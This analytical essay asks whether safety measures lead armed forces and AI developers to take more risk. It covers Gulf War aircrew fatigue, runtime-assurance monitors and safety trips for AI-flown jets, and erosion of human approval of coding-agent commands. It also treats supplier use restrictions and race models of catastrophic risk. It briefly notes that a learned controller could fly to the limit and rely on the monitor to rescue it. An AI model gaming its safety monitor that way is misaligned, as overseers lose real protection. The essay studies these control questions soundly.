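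The passage supports him on workload but is weaker evidence about safety, because equipment that makes a job less tiring need not make it less dangerous. It is also a historian's judgement rather than a measurement, though a well-informed one. Cordesman (1994), in *The Gulf War*, had already drawn on official databases, visits to the battlefield and extensive interviews with commanders from several countries. The passage also attributes the stretching to "effective leaders", which implies that leaders could choose not to do it.

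American forces also had unusually good conditions for sustaining a high tempo in the Gulf War. Rochlin and Demchak point out that the United States had six months to prepare, took spare parts and skilled mechanics from its units in Germany and at home, and worked from Saudi bases that Iraq barely disturbed. M1 tanks were reportedly about 90% reliable in combat, although in 1988 the Army had struggled to train enough people to maintain them in Europe. With so much support, American forces could have kept up a high tempo even with less advanced equipment, so it is impossible to tell from this war how much of the tempo came from new technology.

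### When the crew becomes the limit

The Gulf War provides stronger evidence of what happens after equipment removes one limit. American forces fought around the clock, and *Crew Ratio Implications for 24-Hour War Fighting* (Stiles, 1993) found that in many cases people had replaced machines as the limit on the pace of operations. The crew ratio is the number of crews per aircraft.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a squadron has 20 aircraft and 25 crews. Each aircraft can fly two sorties in daylight, and each crew can fly two a day without exhaustion. The crews could fly 50 sorties, but daylight limits the squadron to 40. Night-vision equipment then lets each aircraft fly three a day, or 60 in total, so crew endurance becomes the limit, at 50. The commander can keep to 50, add five crews to reach 60, or order 60 from the existing crews, who would each average 2.4 sorties a day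 on too little sleep.

GulfLINK (1996), a US government archive of Gulf War documents, includes an Air Force account of 67,151 sorties between 16 January and 28 February 1991, or more than 1,500 a day. The account calls fatigue the most significant and widespread problem among aircrews. Fighter crews routinely flew patrols of six to eight hours and often had to fly another of the same length. Some crews had 30-hour duty days, and rest periods of under six hours were not uncommon. Heavy orders for sorties, especially early in the war, forced units to depart from their normal rest rules, and the Air Force considered fatigue a factor in at least two fatal accidents outside combat.

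Goggles or a better autopilot could be working perfectly when exhaustion causes a fatal accident. Investigators who counted only the collisions the equipment was meant to prevent would find a pure safety gain and miss those deaths. An estimate of the offset should therefore include every kind of accident that the extra operations cause.

The problem returned in 2003. *Performance Under Stress* quotes a news report that drivers in the 3rd Infantry Division kept falling asleep and veering off course during the advance, and that soldiers from the vehicles behind had to walk through a sandstorm to wake them. This division relied most heavily on Blue Force Tracker, which had eased the limits on its communications but not its drivers' need for sleep.

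Commanders could prevent much of this. The Air Force found that units worked well when it assigned some squadrons to fly by day and others by night. Aircrews on the carrier USS America also tired during combat missions, but they had usually recovered by the next day, largely because of careful scheduling.

### The soldier's motive and the commander's

A soldier who takes more risk may be killed himself, but an officer who orders a faster advance usually won't be in the vehicle that runs off the road. The officer's risk-taking is therefore partly moral hazard, since the danger usually falls on others.

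Two other kinds of equipment show how differently users and commanders may respond to safety features. Body armour gives a soldier some reason to expose himself more, but its weight slows and tires him, so it may reduce tempo even if it makes him bolder. Commanders usually decide when troops must wear it, and can value the lives saved more than the lost speed. An aid that steadies an aircraft's approach to a carrier gives the pilot almost no reason to be bolder, since nobody gains from a rougher landing. But the ship's commanders could use it to fly in worse weather or to send out less practised pilots, a change that a study of how pilots landed would miss.

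The earlier intensity model suggests that commanders will not always give up a larger share of a safety gain than their crews would. Suppose a commander counts only half of each accident loss, the benefit of intensity is 2x, and a new device doubles the safety level. He would raise intensity from 2 to 4, and the true accident loss would rise from 4 to 8. For a pilot who counted the whole loss, as the model first assumed, it would rise from 1 to 2. The commander's accident loss is four times the pilot's with either device, but the offset is 300% for both.

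If fuel or maintenance limits intensity to 1.2, the commander is already at that limit before the device arrives. He cannot push harder, so the accident cost falls by half and the offset is zero. The more careful pilot could still push harder, so the 44% offset worked out earlier would still apply. A ruthless force that already runs its equipment to the limit may therefore get only direct savings from a safety device. A force that had been holding back for safety, like the Army in the Afghan mountains, will change its operations the most.

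Commanders also answer for casualties. Rochlin and Demchak saw a marked reluctance among senior American officials to lose troops in 1991, and a strong desire to replace people with technology whatever it cost. That gives commanders a reason to keep a safety gain rather than use it to take more risks, at least in a war they expect to win. Enemy weapons can also discourage risk-taking. Coalition pilots in the Gulf had trained to attack at low level, but Iraqi anti-aircraft fire made this so dangerous that they had to retrain to fly higher. Protection against hitting the ground would have given them little reason to return to low-level attacks.

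## Which AI safeguards would let a force do more, and which would hold it back?

A commander who has kept AI out of a task because it is unsafe may start using it once a safeguard makes it safer. For example, runtime assurance lets engineers allow software they cannot fully verify to fly an aircraft, and accurate confidence estimates let a headquarters stop checking the easy cases. By contrast, a supplier's restrictions on its product only rule out uses. Target checks, geographic limits, abort commands and human approval can speed a force up or slow it down, depending on the rules it followed before and on who can change them.

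### How runtime assurance works

Engineers normally check flight software against its requirements before anyone relies on it. This is very hard for a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training instead of written rules. Runtime assurance moves the check into the flight itself. The arrangement that Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe has four working parts:

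1. A primary controller flies the aircraft and pursues the mission. It can be a person or a learned program, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. A monitor tracks the state of the aircraft and the commands from the primary controller.
3. A switching rule determines when those commands no longer reach the aircraft unchanged.
4. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, then carries out a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft safe.

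The monitor must switch to the backup before the aircraft breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to calculate whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits if it took over now.

Auto GCAS switches fully to its backup, but other designs only adjust the commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built one that blends the primary and backup commands, weighting the backup by λ = e^(−βh) and the primary by 1 − λ. Here h is the safety margin, and β sets how sharply the backup takes over as the margin shrinks. To find h, the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current moment and takes the smallest margin to any limit along the way.

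Suppose that h is in seconds and β is 2 (an invented value). The backup then supplies about 2% of the command when the margin is two seconds, 37% at half a second and all of it at zero. If a pilot half a second from the limit commanded 0 g while the backup commanded 1.5 g, the combined command would be about 0.55 g.

The arrangement matters to a commander because it separates safety from performance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor gets no harder to verify as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers can change that controller without verifying the monitor again. They call this a "near-term certification path" for autonomous systems, but warn that it does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

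Engineers also try to make safeguards less restrictive. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Miller, Zeitler and colleagues looked for the switching rule that would leave an untrusted controller in charge as much as possible without giving up safety. Two of them worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Singletary and colleagues wanted aircraft to operate on the edge of the safe region for long periods, which abrupt, cautious takeovers prevent. The designers of Auto GCAS had the same aim when they put "do not impede" ahead of "avoid collision".

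### A learned pilot in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to test experimental flight controls. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let AI programs fly it. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" dating from the 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

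Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that leaving this system alone was hugely important because the school was giving an airplane to "completely unproven robots". He said every flight still counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

The protection also saved time. DARPA had planned to try the programs on smaller aircraft first, but the programme's manager said in a DARPA statement (2023) that the X-62A let his team skip that phase and save "a year or more".

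In September 2023, AI programs flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The programs were trained in billions of simulated fights, which at first had no rule against overloading the airframe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the engineers added such limits before the live flights, and the testers had the AI fly defensively before they let it attack. In the flights leading up to the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to take control from the AI.

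According to Edwards Air Force Base, the home of the school, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The teams had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Without a separate layer of protection, changes on that scale would normally have required a long pause for checking.

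The safety trips, the safety pilots and the gradual build-up together let the Air Force attempt something it would otherwise have put off or tried without people aboard. This is an adoption effect, since nobody flew more recklessly because of the trips. A rival watching the programme would have seen a new fighting capability arrive early and without accidents.

The tests covered only part of what combat requires. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, jamming, uncooperative opponents or any mission except air combat. The safety trips could stop the AI from breaking the X-62A, but they did not check whether it had chosen the right aircraft to attack.

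Singletary and colleagues flew their blending system on the same aircraft in September 2024, with a human pilot as the primary controller. In one test, the system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and then dive through those limits. In another, the pilot demanded far more than the 4-g limit, and a delay in the controls let the aircraft exceed it, but only by fractions of a g. The system passed all 14 tests, which shows that it can restrain someone deliberately trying to defeat it. The tests did not show whether pilots or planners would attempt more because they had it.

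### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fight alongside crewed fighters. Their design centres on a similar division of labour. In *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, explains that flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, while mission autonomy carries out tactics. The Air Force can update or replace the mission software without touching the safety-critical flight software. The officer in charge of the experimental unit hoped his crews could fly, send in criticisms and have improved software the next day.

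The first two aircraft went from contract to flight in under 18 months and have since moved quickly towards combat. In February 2026, mission software controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground gave it commands, according to *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the Air Force had shown that a crewed fighter could direct one of the aircraft in flight. In November, the aircraft flew in formation and practised attacking opponents beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

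Both types have now fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. AFLCMC, the Air Force's acquisition centre, emphasised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that people had kept oversight of the weapon's release. The Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026).

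The one crash occurred on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A went down shortly after takeoff, injuring no one. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot belongs to the flight autonomy software, which was supposed to be the dependable part of the system, and is separate from the AI that directs the mission. This separation protects a force from errors in the learned mission AI only if the simpler flight software is correct, and this autopilot was itself a new, high-performance design.

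Flights resumed within seven weeks. Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the Air Force's approach of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations, which let it move the programme towards fielding faster. With no crew aboard, an accident means losing money and time but no lives, so removing the pilot makes the consequences of taking risks less serious, much as a safety device does.

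These officials openly present safe separation as a way to speed up fielding. It is unclear how much time it has saved, because the Air Force also changed its contracts, ran competing designs in parallel and brought pilots in early. The pressure for speed also affects decisions that don't involve learned software. In Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026), the colonel who clears weapons for use on aircraft says he has tried to move his engineers from a "99.9% solution" to an 80% one when the need is urgent.

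Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its standards, and that this speeds up military adoption while lowering the level of safety that forces demand. Nuclear engineers had to meet a stated threshold of acceptable risk, but nobody has agreed on one for AI. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, claiming that an AI system is safe can lead a force to adopt it even when its safeguards don't work, and the force then has more accidents with no added protection.

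### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Singletary and colleagues' system needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a safety rule that the computer can express as a number, and a backup manoeuvre that works. All three are available for a fighter near the ground, but many of the tasks that armed forces might give to AI lack at least one.

| Task | What a monitor could measure | Backup |
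|---|---|---|
| Flying near the ground | Time left before a pull-up must begin | Roll level and climb |
| Staying inside a boundary | Time until the aircraft reaches it | Turn away at constant height |
| Choosing a target | Signs of doubt, but not the distance from a mistake | Hold fire, perhaps while under attack |
| Judging an enemy's intentions | Little until events settle the matter | Discard the advice, if nobody has acted on it yet |

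Even in the air, the guarantee covers only the aircraft as modeled. Singletary and colleagues modeled their aircraft as a point in still air with zero angle of attack. That worked because engineers know enough about how F-16s fly to tell when such simplifications are harmless. Nobody understands how neural networks fail as well as that. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that AI failures differ unpredictably from human ones, so experience with human mistakes is a poor guide to where the monitors should go.

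A force that succeeds in handling the hazards it can measure may also become more willing to give AI tasks with hazards it cannot measure. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials saw the X-62A's dogfights mainly as a way to show that people could trust AI to fly a fighter, which would allow more ambitious tests. Trust in its flying is well founded, because the safety trips and safety pilots were there to catch mistakes, but trusting it to choose targets would need separate evidence.

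The comparison with pilots also fails because pilots do their own compensating, whereas a programme office or general staff usually decides how much to delegate to AI. That decision takes months and rests on test reports rather than a feeling of safety, so a safeguard mostly affects how much the force adopts AI. A monitor will not make the software itself fly more boldly unless engineers train the software with the monitor switched on. Hobbs and colleagues note that some researchers do this to keep a program from causing damage as it learns. If training does not penalise triggering the monitor, the program could learn to fly right up to the limit and depend on the monitor to rescue it.

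### Unfamiliar inputs and honest confidence

An AI system that identifies vehicles in photographs may be reliable on images like those it was trained on but fail badly on others. One safeguard flags inputs that look unlike the training data. Another attaches a confidence estimate to each answer, calibrated so that the system is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. With both, a commander can better judge which answers need a second look and which can be used without one.

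Suppose, with invented figures, that a system labels 1,000 images a day and gets 50 wrong, so the staff check every label. Confidence estimates are then used to pick out 800 images on which the system is 99.5% accurate. These contain 4 errors, and the other 200 contain 46. A commander who can accept one error in 100 now acts on the 800 labels without waiting for a check. The force operates much faster, but if the staff used to catch every error, it now makes 4 mistakes a day instead of none.

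But people who have to check 1,000 images get tired. If the staff used to catch only half of the errors, 25 got through each day. With 200 images to check, they might catch nine errors in ten, so about 5 would get through, plus the 4 in the unchecked pile. The force is then both faster and more accurate. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how good the human checking was, which armies rarely measure.

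Flags for unfamiliar inputs will hold a force back most at the start of a war, when new camouflage, smoke and damaged vehicles make many things look unfamiliar. Commanders will also be under the most pressure then to raise the threshold for flagging or ignore the flags. An opponent can also try to disguise a target as something familiar, and the system may then misidentify it with high confidence. Confidence estimates that were accurate in peacetime can become misleading as the enemy adapts. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* lists this kind of drift, along with uncertainty and incomplete information, among the problems that a follow-on research programme called AIR plans to study.

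### Target checks, boundaries and abort commands

A check for friendly forces makes it reasonable for a commander to fire at longer range, as identification devices for tanks would have. Checks for civilians are harder to build because civilians carry no device that answers a signal, and when the system misses a civilian, it gives the same result as when no one is there.

An effective check for civilians can also increase the total harm if commanders work to a fixed limit on the risk of each strike. Suppose the rules allow a strike only if the chance of hitting civilians is below 5%. A force carries out 100 strikes at a risk of 4% each, and should expect to hit civilians in 4 of them. It rules out another 150 strikes because their risk is 8%. A new check then halves the risk of every strike. The expected number of incidents from the original strikes falls to 2, but the other 150 strikes are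 now allowed at a risk of 4% each, which adds 6. The expected total doubles from 4 to 8, although each strike is safer and the commander has obeyed the rule. A limit on total harm, instead of harm per strike, would prevent this.

Geographic limits keep an aircraft or weapon inside a chosen area. Singletary and colleagues describe a small drone that stopped from more than 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a virtual wall. A commander who could not otherwise rely on an autonomous weapon might release it if it were confined to a patch of empty sea. The limit also restricts the commander, because the weapon cannot follow an enemy who leaves the area. Of the safeguards covered here, geographic limits have the most direct effect on shared risk, because they can keep an aircraft out of a neighbour's airspace regardless of the onboard software's output.

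An abort command encourages earlier launches because it makes them reversible. If a weapon needs 20 minutes to reach its target and the staff need 15 minutes to confirm what the target is, a careful commander without an abort command waits for confirmation, and the weapon arrives after 35 minutes. With an abort command, the commander launches immediately and still has 5 minutes to call off the strike when the answer comes. If the strike goes ahead, the weapon arrives after 20 minutes.

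The gain from an abort command depends on the radio link. If one launch in five is a mistake and the enemy blocks one abort signal in ten, 2% of launches will hit something the commander would have spared. Before the commander could abort, the figure was zero. Enemy jamming makes the command most likely to fail in the fighting for which the commander wanted it. A weapon that turns back when it loses contact would avoid this problem, but it would let the enemy defeat every attack with a jammer.

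### Human approval in practice

A rule that a person must approve each attack limits a force to the speed at which people can decide. American tests have kept the rule so far. Aerospace America describes a test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in which pilots in an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two uncrewed XQ-58s in a simulated fight beyond visual range. Even the programs that had learned by trial and error needed permission before taking a simulated shot.

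A commander can weaken a rule requiring human approval without abolishing it, by giving each operator more aircraft to supervise or having them approve a plan instead of each shot. Operators can also start approving out of habit. Evidence that people check a machine less as it proves reliable would suggest that the rule restrains a force less each year, even if its wording never changes.

One such sign comes from the uncrewed aircraft programme. Cantwell reports that pilots at first wanted as much information and control as possible, but asked for less data as they gained confidence, especially in virtual practice. This reduced their workload, as intended. They may still have checked the remaining data just as carefully, and the account comes from officers responsible for the programme, who gave no measurements.

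A controlled US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), found no such fading. In it, 17 Army aviators handled four tasks at once on a simulator and could hand any of them to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. They used the automation about equally in both cases, and their stated trust in it did not predict how much they used it. Using it improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues infer that the aviators kept monitoring the automation.

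The task and the workload did affect how much the aviators delegated. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 cases, but communications in only 25. When the workload was higher, they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on, which suggests that a commander who raises the tempo will get more delegation without ordering it. However, each trial lasted only about five minutes, so the study could not show how months of good performance would affect delegation. The aviators used automation that was 70% reliable as much as automation that was 90% reliable, which casts some doubt on the idea that honest figures about reliability will lead people to adjust how much they delegate.

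Longer-term evidence comes from programmers who use AI agents. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

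Users scrutinized larger decisions more closely, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This is an argument for military forces to ask people to approve a few important choices instead of every step.

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the individual requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic promoted the change partly because it let the agent work unsupervised for longer, and business customers who used the check produced about 25% more finished changes to their code. By the test figures, a user could encounter nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as before without letting more through, so a 25% increase in output is far too small to cancel the safety gain. However, Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the customers who adopted the check may have been busier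 to begin with.

An earlier Anthropic study found that experience had a more mixed effect on supervision. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, these users stopped checking each step and stepped in when something looked unusual. That can be a better way to supervise, provided there is time to step in. An operator can't undo a missile strike the way a programmer can often undo a bad edit.

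### Restrictions set by a supplier

A supplier can refuse to let a customer use its system for certain purposes, either by contract or by how it builds the system. This is the clearest example of a safeguard that holds a force back. It doesn't make the permitted uses any safer, so it gives a commander no reason to take more risk. In 2026 the US government treated such a refusal as a threat.

Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. *Supply Chain Risk Designation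 Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But in August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Armed forces do not always resist safeguards that hold them back. The Air Force kept people in charge of releasing weapons from its uncrewed aircraft in the same year that the Pentagon rejected a limit on autonomous weapons set by Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The two rules overlap, but the Air Force can relax its own whenever a war seems to require it, whereas it would have needed Anthropic's consent to relax the other.

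The dispute was therefore at least as much about who controls a limit as about what it forbids. The court's reasoning could apply to much more than restrictions on use. For example, a runtime monitor that an outside company could update remotely would also give that company influence over a weapon, even if the monitor made the weapon safer and more useful.

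## Can making a technology safer raise the danger both rivals face?

A government deciding whether to field a dangerous weapon must consider its rival's response, which the single-operator model left out. If the weapon becomes safer and one side fields it, the other may rush its own version into service to avoid losing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model such a race and show that a safety improvement can make a shared disaster more likely, depending largely on how much the two sides were holding back beforehand.

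### The rules of the race

Two states compete to be first to use a new technology successfully, which would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. A state at level 1 has only one version, which is dangerous because it is at the limit of what that state understands. A state at level 2 can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it with no risk of disaster or failure.

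Each round has four steps:

1. Both states see each other's level. They then decide at the same time whether to deploy, and which version.
2. The state with the more capable version goes first, or chance decides if the versions are equal. Its attempt ends in victory, in a disaster for both sides or in a harmless failure.
3. After a harmless failure, the other state makes its attempt, if it chose to deploy.
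4. If nobody has won or caused a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of rising one level, and a new round begins.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. The enmity between them, e, is a number between 0 and 1. At an enmity of 0.3, a state facing certain defeat would accept up to a 30% chance of disaster if it would win the rest of the time.

### A safety gain that backfires

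In the published example, enmity is 0.3, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard starts at level 1. Each state has a 25% chance of rising a level per round. The leader's weaker version has a 45% chance of winning, a 50% chance of failing harmlessly and a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Its strongest version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time, so it nearly always ends the race in a win or a disaster. The laggard's only version fails harmlessly half the time.

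Full deployment means using the most capable version a state can build. It carries the same risk of disaster for the leader and the laggard, and Stafford and colleagues vary that risk to see how both respond. The overall risk in the table is the chance that the race ends in disaster, however many rounds it takes.

| Disaster risk of full deployment | Leader | Laggard | If the laggard catches up | Overall risk |
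|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Both use the weaker version | 3.7% |
| About 17% to 20% | Uses the weaker version | Waits | Both use the strongest version | 9% to 10% |
| Below about 17% | Uses the strongest version | Deploys | Both use the strongest version | 18% at the top of the range, 5.3% at a risk of 5% |

If research cuts the risk of full deployment from 22% to 19%, the overall risk rises from 3.7% to 9.6%. If the research cuts the risk of full deployment to 16%, the overall risk rises to 17%.

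The upper threshold comes from what the states would do if they were tied at level 2. If each expects the other to use the weaker version, a state gets an expected payoff of −0.224 from using it too, and about −0.014 minus the risk of full deployment from switching to the strongest version. The strongest version is therefore the better choice when that risk is below about 21%. Above that level, the leader waits while it is ahead because a tie would not be very dangerous. Below it, the leader expects a reckless contest if the laggard catches up, so it tries to win early with its weaker version.

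At the lower threshold, the laggard does almost equally well by waiting or deploying. When full deployment carries a 17% risk, its expected payoff is −0.349 if it waits and −0.348 if it deploys. But once the laggard deploys, the leader has a strong reason to use its strongest version, which goes first and usually wins before the laggard can cause a disaster. Using it raises the leader's expected payoff from about −0.28 to −0.19. A tiny change in the laggard's payoff thus nearly doubles the overall risk.

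A large enough safety gain can outweigh this reaction. If the risk of full deployment starts at 19%, the overall risk falls only if the gain cuts the risk of full deployment to below about 9%. If it starts above 20%, even a cut to 5% leaves the overall risk at 5.3%, which is more than the original 3.7%. Both states would be safer than when they were waiting only if the risk of full deployment fell below about 3.5%, but the example goes no lower than 5% because it assumes that the strongest version is never safer than the weaker one.

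Stafford and colleagues call all of this risk compensation. Some of it is an adoption effect, because nobody uses the strongest version above 20%. The offset can be calculated for a cut from 19% to 16%, since tied states already use the strongest version at 19%. If behaviour didn't change, this cut would lower the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points. Instead, the overall risk rises by 7.6 points, an offset of more than 1,900%.

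### Why safety gains help more between bitter enemies

Greater enmity makes states accept more danger to avoid losing. At an enmity of 0.6, the two thresholds rise from about 17% and 20% to about 31% and 34%. Cutting the risk of full deployment from 30% to 16% raises the overall risk between the less hostile states from 3.7% to 17%, because they held back at 30% but deploy fully at 16%. The same cut lowers the overall risk between the more hostile states from 32% to 17%, because they were already deploying fully.

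In Modeling Cooperation's companion model of competing AI companies, safety improvements always reduce risk if more performance is already prohibitively expensive. The same logic applied to the ruthless commander whose equipment was already at its limit. In the company model, an improvement raises total risk only under two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The backfire in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is so abrupt partly because each state has at most two versions to choose from until it masters the technology. A slightly safer technology can therefore move a state straight from a 5% risk to a 20% risk, whereas a state with many versions could increase its risk gradually.

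Hostility itself never makes the race safer. Even when full deployment is most dangerous, the more hostile pair's overall risk is about 8%, more than twice the less hostile pair's. Safety gains help hostile rivals because their race is already so dangerous.

A government may still have reason to withhold safeguards from the enemies it fears most, because the overall risk measures only the chance of a disaster, not who wins. A safer weapon is also more likely to succeed. Cutting the disaster risk from 30% to 16% raises the strongest version's chance of winning on a first attempt from 65% to 79%. In the model, even a state that was certain to lose would accept this, because defeat is valued at −0.6 and disaster at −1. A real government would want to know how likely a disaster was before helping an enemy win.

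The safety gain in the model also reaches both states at once. When a government shares a safeguard it already has, only the recipient's technology becomes safer, so the recipient gains ground. Stafford and colleagues did not model this case, but they compared a race with a clear leader to a tied one. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well, the laggard gambles. Catching up then makes the race safer because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is milder or the laggard is too weak to gamble, catching up makes the race more dangerous because a state that had been sitting out starts to deploy. A safeguard that also taught the recipient how to build better weapons could have either effect.

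### Restraint that depends on the other side

Making a technology safer can only undo restraint if the rivals were holding back in the first place. Stafford and colleagues always report the safest outcome the two states could settle into, but the states may settle into a more dangerous one. For example, if two tied states have an enmity of 0.3 and full deployment carries a 25% risk, both will use the weaker version if each expects the other to, and the chance of disaster is 8.7%. But if each expects the other to use the strongest version, each does better by matching it (a payoff of −0.37 against −0.47), and the chance of disaster is 26%.

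Cutting the risk from full deployment to 16% would bring the danger for both pairs of states to about 17%. That nearly doubles the danger for the states that trusted each other to hold back and cuts it by more than a third for the states that did not. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a similar situation among firms developing a dangerous technology. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot observe one another well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up.

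The backfire is therefore most plausible where rivals have together avoided a dangerous step. Stafford and colleagues suggested fully autonomous weapons as an example. They argued in 2022 that the major powers had held off for fear of horrific mistakes, and that partial advances in safety might lead them to go ahead.

### Unequal rivals, unbearable defeats and races without a finish

The two states in the model are identical apart from their knowledge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead let rivals differ in underlying capability and in how bad they think a disaster would be. Each state chooses how much performance to give up for safety, and a lead in performance raises its chance of winning. More enmity again reduced safety or left it unchanged, whatever the states knew about each other's capabilities. A state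 also chose a lower level of safety when its rival thought a disaster would be less bad.

They did not examine what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve, so they did not test the backfire directly. But their results suggest that sharing a safeguard may make the race more or less dangerous if it reveals how advanced its owner is. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, rivals sharply cut back on safety if they learn that they are nearly even. When a small lead matters less, open knowledge of capabilities usually lowers the risk, because a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to gamble.

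The assumption that disaster is worse than defeat matters more. Some governments may see conquest as no better than annihilation. As enmity approaches 1, tied states in the example use the strongest version at any risk up to 50%, the highest the example allows. A safety gain can then only make a tied race safer, because fear of disaster was not holding either state back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model of the race to artificial general intelligence in which even an enormous disaster deters nobody. The disaster would harm every player equally, so its size drops out of each player's choice between waiting and deploying. If that were right, fear of disaster would do little to restrain players, and a safeguard that reduced the fear would do little to embolden them. But the harm drops out only if a player faces the same danger whether it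 waits or deploys. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that waits makes disaster less likely, so the danger can restrain it.

Military competition also rarely ends with one permanent winner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that keep competing and continually choose how fast to advance. Both are safe while their technology stays below a threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. If either crosses it, both risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. When this risk is low, the firms can settle into racing, and if they start tied at the threshold, they can't sustain a permanent agreement to go slowly. A higher risk makes restraint easier to sustain, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. But faster safety progress does too, presumably because a firm that waits doesn't have to wait as long.

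This suggests a distinction the two-state model misses. A device that makes it less dangerous to exceed safe limits could encourage a race, while research that keeps extending those limits could discourage one, and the same discovery may do both.

Stafford and colleagues found that their main results hold when there are more than two racers, when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when no level of knowledge makes the technology perfectly safe. In races with many competitors, however, there may be less restraint for a safety improvement to reduce. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

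### Three AI labs that speed up but end up safer

A newer model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), quantifies partial compensation. It has three AI labs that share the risk of a catastrophe while competing to be ahead. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In the baseline, the labs put 5% into safety research and 50% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario and did not estimate it, so the changes the model predicts are more informative than the levels.

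Gan then made every lab in the model put 25% of its computing power into safety. The labs responded by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, but the chance of catastrophe still fell, to 53.6%. If they had kept capability research at 50%, Gan's equations imply that it would have fallen to about 46%. The labs' response therefore offset about a quarter of the safety benefit, reducing the drop in risk from 29 percentage points to 21.

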